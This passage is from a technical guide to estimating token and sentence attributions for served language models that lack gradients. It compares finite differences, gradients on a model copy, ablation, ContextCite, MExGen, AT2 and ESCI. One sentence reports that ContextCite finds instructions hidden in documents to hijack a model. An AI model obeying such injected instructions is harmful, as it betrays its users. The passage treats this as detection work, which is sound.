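If the runtime adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each value, a forward difference with step size h has noise with standard deviation √2·σ/h. Averaging N repeats of both runs divides this by √N. For σ = 0.05 and h = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.71, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 50 repeats. Doing this for 1,000 tokens takes about 50,000 forward passes.

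| Error | Does repeating the same query help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the target | No | A smaller step or central differences |
| Rounding in bf16 or fp16 | No, if the batch is the same | fp32 arithmetic, a larger step |
| Varying batches | Yes | A fixed batch size, batch-invariant kernels |
| Quantized activations | No | A larger step, several step sizes |
| Expert switches | No | Comparing several step sizes |
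| Rounded log-probabilities | Rarely | A larger step |
| Tokens missing from the list | No | A different target |

Varying a query slightly can reduce an error that stays the same when the query is repeated exactly. With ten different step sizes, for example, the target rounds up at some and down at others, so a line fitted through the ten values partly averages out the rounding. Random noise larger than the rounding unit can have the same effect, because it makes repeated values fall on both sides of the true one.

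Forward differences for all tokens use the same unperturbed value f(x), so an error in f(x) affects every score. If f(x) is 0.0625 too high and h is 0.5, every score is 0.125 too low. The ranking of signed scores doesn't change, but their sum over 1,000 tokens is 125 too low. Checking the sum against a run with the whole prompt perturbed would reveal the error. Central differences avoid it because they don't use f(x).

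### What low-precision training has learned

Zeroth-order training methods such as MeZO run into the same limits. *QuZO* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2025) perturbs weights that can take only 4-bit or 8-bit values, so the random perturbation must be rounded too. This rounding biases the usual estimator, which uses the perturbation twice, once to move the weights and once to multiply the measured slope. Suppose the perturbation is 0.3 and only whole numbers are possible. Stochastic rounding gives 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, which is right on average. But the square of the rounded number also averages 0.3, when it should be 0.3² = 0.09. QuZO rounds the same perturbation twice, independently, so the product of the two results averages 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

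With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, QuZO fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to a score of 68.1 on SQuAD, a reading test. Backpropagation at the same precision, with the straight-through estimator, reached 30.0, and full-precision backpropagation reached 90.7. On the inference test RTE, however, QuZO scored 54.9, while another 4-bit method scored 66.8. Zhou and colleagues say they have not yet implemented the training with real low-precision kernels.

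*Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces QZO, a method that avoids rounding the perturbation. A quantized weight is an integer times a scale factor, and QZO perturbs only the scale factor, which is continuous. It also clips each measured slope to the range from −100 to 100. Without clipping, extreme slopes made training collapse within 1,000 steps on Llama 2 7B. On a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B, QZO scored 88.3 on SQuAD, against 86.9 for MeZO on the 16-bit model, but on the small inference test CB it scored 69.6 against MeZO's 91.1. QZO improved a 2-bit Llama 2 13B from 57.6% to 80.5% on film reviews, but only from 53.1% to 54.5% on RTE.

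*Robust and Efficient Zeroth-Order LLM Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Bayesian Subspace Optimizer* (Feng and Huang, 2026) treats each finite difference as a noisy measurement. Its method, BSZO, estimates the noise from the gap between each new measurement and its predicted value, and shrinks the estimated slopes towards zero when the noise is large. On OPT-13B in bf16, BSZO averaged 73.8% over six tasks, compared with 67.1% for MeZO. A rival method, HiZOO, fell from 69.5% on OPT-1.3B in fp32 to 55.6% on OPT-13B in bf16. Model size changed along with precision, so this drop alone doesn't show that HiZOO is fragile at low precision, as Feng and Huang suggest it is. In a fairer test, which used OPT-1.3B in bf16 throughout, the noise estimate raised accuracy on RTE from 57.8% to 66.4% with eight directions per step, but lowered it slightly with one.

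They scaled their random perturbations by 0.0001, which is close to the limit of bf16 precision. Near a weight of 0.03, bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so about 46% of normally distributed perturbations at that scale leave the weight unchanged. They also observed that identical inputs and random seeds could give different losses in 16-bit arithmetic.

These remedies help attribution only in part:

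- **Double rounding** corrects a product of two perturbations. The score of a single token has no such product. It is simpler to calculate the rounded embedding before sending it and record which direction the run really tested.
- **Perturbing a continuous quantity** is already possible, since attribution changes embeddings and leaves the quantized weights alone. Rounded activations remain a problem.
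- **Clipping** keeps one bad step from ruining a training run. In attribution, a clipped slope is a wrong score, and an extreme value is better treated as a reason to measure again.
- **Noise-weighted estimates** carry over best. But BSZO assumes random noise, so it can't correct a rounding error that repeats, and shrinking all scores by the same factor doesn't change their ranking.

### Checking an estimate

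Sending the unperturbed prompt about 20 times, under the same traffic as the real measurements, gives an estimate of σ. If the results are all identical, the runtime is repeatable, but rounding errors can still be as large as δ. If all the logits between 16 and 32 are multiples of 0.125, the runtime rounded them to bf16, even if it returns them in another format.

Sweeping the step size helps check an estimate, because a good one should stay nearly constant over a range of steps. The table uses an invented target, 20.02 + 3h + h²/2, whose exact slope at h = 0 is 3.

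| h | Estimate from fp32 values | Estimate from bf16 values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.005 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 3.01 | 6.25 |
| 0.05 | 3.025 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.05 | 3.75 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 3.125 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |

The fp32 estimates level off at 3 as h shrinks. The bf16 estimates jump around below h = 0.2 and drift upward above 0.5, which leaves only a narrow usable range. If a token has no stable range, its score isn't reliable. The best step can differ between tokens, so the sweep should cover several tokens, including some with low scores.

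Finite-difference scores can be checked on a small model from the same family, which can run in ordinary PyTorch, where a backward pass gives the exact scores. The finite-difference code should first reproduce these in fp32 or double precision, because a mismatch there points to a programming error or a bad step size. Running the small model on the serving runtime, with the large model's number format and quantization, then shows how much accuracy the runtime loses. The comparison should cover the ranking of tokens as well as the size of the errors. The large model's errors may be worse because it has more layers in which to round.

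## Ways to get attributions when the serving runtime has no gradients

Finite differences estimate the served model's own gradient, but they take at least one forward pass per token, and rounding error can ruin the estimate. Other ways to get scores are usually easier. One can compute exact gradients on a second copy of the model, delete parts of the prompt and measure how the output changes, train a fast predictor of what deletion would do, or explain a different model that gives similar answers.

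### A second copy with a backward pass

Anyone who has the weight files can keep using the fast runtime to generate answers, and load the same weights into PyTorch to compute attributions for those answers with a backward pass.

The Captum toolkit has one wrapper for gradient methods and another for methods that alter the prompt, such as ablation and Shapley value sampling (*LLM Attribution Classes*). It is safer to give Captum the served answer to explain, because otherwise the local copy generates its own, which may differ. Inseq, a similar toolkit, scores every input token separately for each output token (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*).

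The main obstacle is hardware. Running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about 1 TB of GPU memory, according to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024). The paper also surveys 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, even though much better open models were available.

NDIF is a shared service that keeps large open models loaded. The user writes an experiment with the nnsight library as if the model were on a local machine, and the library turns the code into a graph that specifies which internal values to read, change or differentiate. If the user sets one option, the library sends this graph to NDIF, which runs it alongside the model and returns only the values the user asked to save. Many users share one copy of the model, so nobody has to load the weights for a single experiment. The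 service only helps if it hosts the right model, which rules out private fine-tuned models. The prompt also has to leave the user's machines.

### How far the copy differs from the served model

The copy has the same weights but different kernels, and often a different number format. Its gradient therefore belongs to a slightly different function.

The same mismatch occurs in reinforcement learning, where developers commonly generate text with vLLM or SGLang and compute gradients in a separate training framework. The two systems assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. LMSYS presented SGLang's deterministic mode partly as a step towards reproducible reinforcement learning.

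In 2025 experiments by Yuan and colleagues, a change of system setup alone moved one bf16 logit difference by 0.125. Two separate engines also differ in their kernels, so the mismatch between them is probably at least as large. Even with a single PyTorch model, according to Captum, processing an answer in one pass may give slightly different logits from generating it token by token.

A shift of about 0.1 hardly matters for a sentence whose removal lowers the log-probability by 5, but it could change the ranking of tokens with small scores. Unlike a finite difference, the backward pass doesn't divide the error by a small step size.

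Quantization can cause a larger mismatch. If the runtime serves 4-bit weights, the copy should use the same rounded weights, unpacked to 16 bits if necessary. Rounded activations are harder to reproduce.

Comparing log-probabilities shows whether the copy is close enough:

1. Save the exact token indices of the served prompt and answer, including the chat template and any date it inserts.
2. Run these tokens through the copy and compare the log-probability of each answer token with the runtime's value.
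3. Delete a few sentences from the prompt and compare how much the answer's log-probability drops in each system.

Small scattered differences are normal in bf16. A large gap from the first answer token onwards suggests a different template or different weights. The third step matters because the runtime and the copy can agree on one prompt and still respond differently when the prompt changes. Suppose the answer's log-probability is −12.0 in the runtime and −12.2 in the copy, and deleting a sentence lowers these to −19.1 and −19.0. The drops are 7.1 and 6.8, so the copy is accurate enough to identify that sentence as important.

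### Deleting text instead of differentiating

If the weights are unavailable, or there is no room for a second copy of the model, one can remove tokens from the input and measure how much the log-probability of a fixed answer changes. This method, token ablation, is a finite difference with a full step, so the change is usually far larger than the rounding error. It also works on the model as served, since the runtime only has to return log-probabilities and doesn't need to accept embeddings.

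Ablation measures how removing a piece of text changes the model's output. It can detect effects that a gradient misses because of saturation, but its results also include the effects of damaging the prompt. A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in the intact prompt, and the same backward pass can score the model's internal components, which deleting text can't do.

Leave-one-out, which removes one sentence at a time, takes 41 forward passes for a prompt of 40 sentences. Like other single ablations, it gives no credit to redundant evidence. If two sentences both contain the answer, and the target is 2 when at least one is present and −2 when neither is, both score zero.

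### ContextCite: a linear model of random deletions

Deleting several sentences at once avoids this problem. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, fit a linear model to the results of random deletions:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences. The user's question and the model's answer stay fixed.
2. Draw n random lists of d zeros and ones. Each source has an even chance of getting a one, which means it stays.
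3. For each list vᵢ, delete the sources marked zero, run the model forward, and record the probability pᵢ of the original answer.
4. Convert each probability to yᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
5. Find the weights w and constant b that minimize Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·vᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.
6. Use wⱼ as the score of source j.

The method takes n forward passes. The LASSO penalty, λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|, sets most weights to exactly zero. As with random signs in finite differences, a few important inputs are easier to find than many. In one example, 32 passes were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would take 99. Each pass also processes only about half of the context.

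In the repeated-answer example, the second sentence is also missing in half of the runs that lack the first. The target therefore averages 0 without the first sentence and 2 with it. The table leaves out the small effect of the penalty and adds a case in which the target reaches 2 only when both sentences are present.

| Case | Leave-one-out scores | Linear fit to random deletions |
|---|---|---|
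| Either sentence is enough | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| The model needs both | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |

The linear scores add up to the total change of 4 in both cases, but they are the same across the two cases, so they can't show whether the sentences duplicate or complement each other.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using news summaries and two sets of questions. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when they deleted the top-ranked sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. With 32 passes, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention weights, L1 gradient norms and semantic similarity.

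Both measures favour a method that learns from deletions. The gradient baseline was also weak, since it used unsigned norms. The experiments show that ContextCite predicts deletions well, but they don't show how it compares with AttnLRP or other strong gradient methods. In a more practical test, using documents with hidden instructions meant to hijack the model, ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

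### Long prompts and text-only interfaces

MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, first scores sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores the resulting mix of units. One of its algorithms, C-LIME, adapts an older method called LIME, and both fit a linear model to altered inputs. C-LIME runs the model about 5 to 10 times per unit and removes at most two or three units at a time.

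For a prompt of 40 sentences, leave-one-out takes 41 runs. If the top 10 sentences are then split into four phrases each, the prompt has 70 units, and five runs per unit add 350. The total is 391 runs, compared with 1,001 for ablating every token of a 1,000-token prompt.

Removing only a few units keeps the altered prompt close to the real one, while ContextCite removes about half of the context each time. With the same units and number of runs, C-LIME clearly beat ordinary LIME on a small summarization model. The MExGen experiments did not include ContextCite, so it isn't clear which approach is better for current models. Plain leave-one-out came close to C-LIME in most of the tests, so it is a sensible first choice.

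MExGen also works when an interface returns only text. It generates a new answer for each altered prompt and measures how similar it is to the original answer. This takes longer than scoring a fixed answer, since the model has to generate every token again.

The resulting scores agree only moderately with those based on log-probabilities. Across two small models and two algorithms, the rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.58, depending on the similarity measure. In a study with 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought explanations based on BERTScore, a text similarity measure, better showed how the model produced its summary, and 35% chose those based on log-probabilities. But people can't see what a model relied on, so this is evidence about how convincing the explanations look.

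Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities when they are available. A list of only the most likely tokens isn't enough, so for one model they appended the answer to the prompt, set the interface to generate no new tokens, and requested the log-probabilities of the input.

Asking the model which sentences mattered takes only one query, but its rankings were less faithful than C-LIME's. On news summaries from Granite-3.3-8B, C-LIME scored 18.9 and the model's own ranking scored 9.5, measured by the area under the curve of the drop in log-probability (higher is better). The gap was smaller for the much larger DeepSeek-V3, where C-LIME scored 14.1 and the model's own ranking 13.5 on one dataset, using a text-based measure.

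### AT2: learning which attention heads to trust

ContextCite starts from scratch for each answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead train one predictor for all prompts. Their method, AT2, uses attention weights, which the model computes anyway. In one example, a question asks for the length of a player's shortest field goal. One head attends strongly to the distances in the text, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging all the heads would mix the useful ones with the rest, so AT2 learns a coefficient for each:

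score(s) = Σ θ_ℓh A_ℓh(s), summed over every layer ℓ and head h,

where A_ℓh(s) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ pays to source s, averaged over the answer's tokens.

Training fits the coefficients θ by deleting random parts of the prompt in 2,000 examples, 32 times each, and adjusting θ until the scores predict the effects of the deletions. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but a new answer then needs no deletions. ContextCite needs 32 passes for every answer, so it uses more passes in total after about 2,000 answers.

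Tests of AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model covered attribution to context passages and to the reasoning model's intermediate thoughts. AT2 consistently beat L1 gradient norms and average attention, and did about as well as fitting a new linear model to many deletions for each answer. Coefficients trained on a general dataset worked nearly as well as those trained on the task itself. As with ContextCite, the tests measured the effects of deletion, which AT2 learns to predict.

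AT2 needs attention weights that fused kernels don't store. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recompute the relevant weights from hidden states. Even with this recomputation, AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass and an eighth of the time of one backward pass, which suggests that their backward pass took about four times as long as the forward pass. With frozen weights, the two passes need similar amounts of arithmetic, so a better-tuned backward pass could narrow the gap. On vLLM, the queries and keys that vLLM Hook captures should be enough to recompute the attention weights, and ORIGAMI can export the larger weights directly.

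The coefficients are specific to one model, so after fine-tuning or heavy quantization it would be wise to test them on new deletions before relying on them.

### Explaining a different model

If the weights are secret, one can feed the served prompt and answer to a smaller open model and compute that model's gradients. This takes little work, but the scores explain the smaller model rather than the served one. ABLE can recognize related models from their gradient-times-input scores, which suggests that the scores of unrelated models differ in systematic ways. A smaller model from the same family is therefore probably a better choice than an unrelated one, but it isn't necessarily a reliable substitute.

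It is safer to use the small model only to choose which sentences to test on the served model. Testing its ten highest-scoring sentences takes 11 queries, one with the unchanged prompt and one with each sentence deleted. As with AtP\*, these tests expose false positives but miss any sentence that the small model ranks too low.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a surrogate on the target model's answers. Their method, ESCI, has two parts:

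- **An energy model** reads sentence embeddings and learns to give a low number, called the energy, to real pairs of prompt and answer, and a high number to mismatched pairs.
- **An interpreter** learns to select a few prompt sentences that have low energy with a chosen answer sentence, while the sentences it leaves out have high energy.

Collecting the training data takes about 20,000 queries, and explaining an answer afterwards takes none. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that a version of LIME that uses 1,000 queries per prompt would reach the same total after 20 prompts. Leave-one-out, which takes 16 queries for a typical 15-sentence prompt, would reach it after 1,250 prompts.

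The measure of agreement was how often ESCI's top sentence was among another method's top two, on the task of turning a list of facts into a biography. With 15 sentences, a randomly chosen one would be in the top two about 13% of the time.

| Compared with | ESCI's top sentence is in its top two |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy string matching | 71% |
| Attention rollout | 71% |
| Leave-one-out | 58% |
| LIME with log-probabilities | 47% |
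| GradientSHAP | 46% |
| Gradient times input | 28% |

ESCI agrees with simple string matching more often than with leave-one-out, which measures the target model's behaviour. That fits its training, since the energy model learns which sentences go together without any information about how the target model computes its answer. ESCI's low agreement with gradient times input is less informative, because that method agreed poorly with all the others too.

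Rezaee and colleagues also prompted Llama-3.1-8B with only the selected sentences, then with only the remaining ones, and measured how much better the first prompt preserved the original statement. ESCI scored 0.108, text-only LIME 0.131 and random selection −0.244. When measured by log-probabilities, ESCI scored 0.124 and string matching scored 0.725.

On the second model, Gemma-2-9B, the score with the selected sentences is exactly 0.180 higher than on Llama for each of ESCI, string matching, text-only LIME and Gemini's rankings, and the score with the remaining sentences is exactly 0.060 higher. Independent measurements are very unlikely to differ by the same amounts across four methods, so the comparison needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

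### The options for a 1,000-token prompt

The table assumes a prompt of 40 sentences and counts a backward pass as one forward pass.

| Option | Access needed | Forward passes per explanation | Does it explain the model as served? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input on a PyTorch copy | Weights and enough GPU memory | 2 | Nearly, if the weights and quantization match |
| Integrated gradients on a copy, 50 steps | Same | 100 | Same |
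| Gradients through NDIF | A hosted open model | 2 | Nearly, if it is the same model |
| Finite differences, one token at a time | Embedding input, precise target values | 1,001 | Yes, with rounding error |
| Token ablation | Log-probability of a fixed answer | 1,001 | Yes, for deletions |
| Sentence ablation | Same | 41 | Yes, for deletions |
| ContextCite | Same | 32, on shortened prompts | Yes, as a linear approximation |
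| MExGen, sentences then phrases | Text is enough | About 390, each generating an answer if only text is available | Yes, but less precisely from text alone |
| AT2 | Attention weights or hidden states | Less than 1, after about 64,000 for training | Through a learned approximation |
| Gradients of a smaller open model | Text | 2, on the smaller model | No, unless deletions on the served model confirm the scores |
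| ESCI | Text | 0, after about 20,000 queries for training | Only through patterns in its answers |
| The model's own ranking | Text | 1 query | Not reliably |
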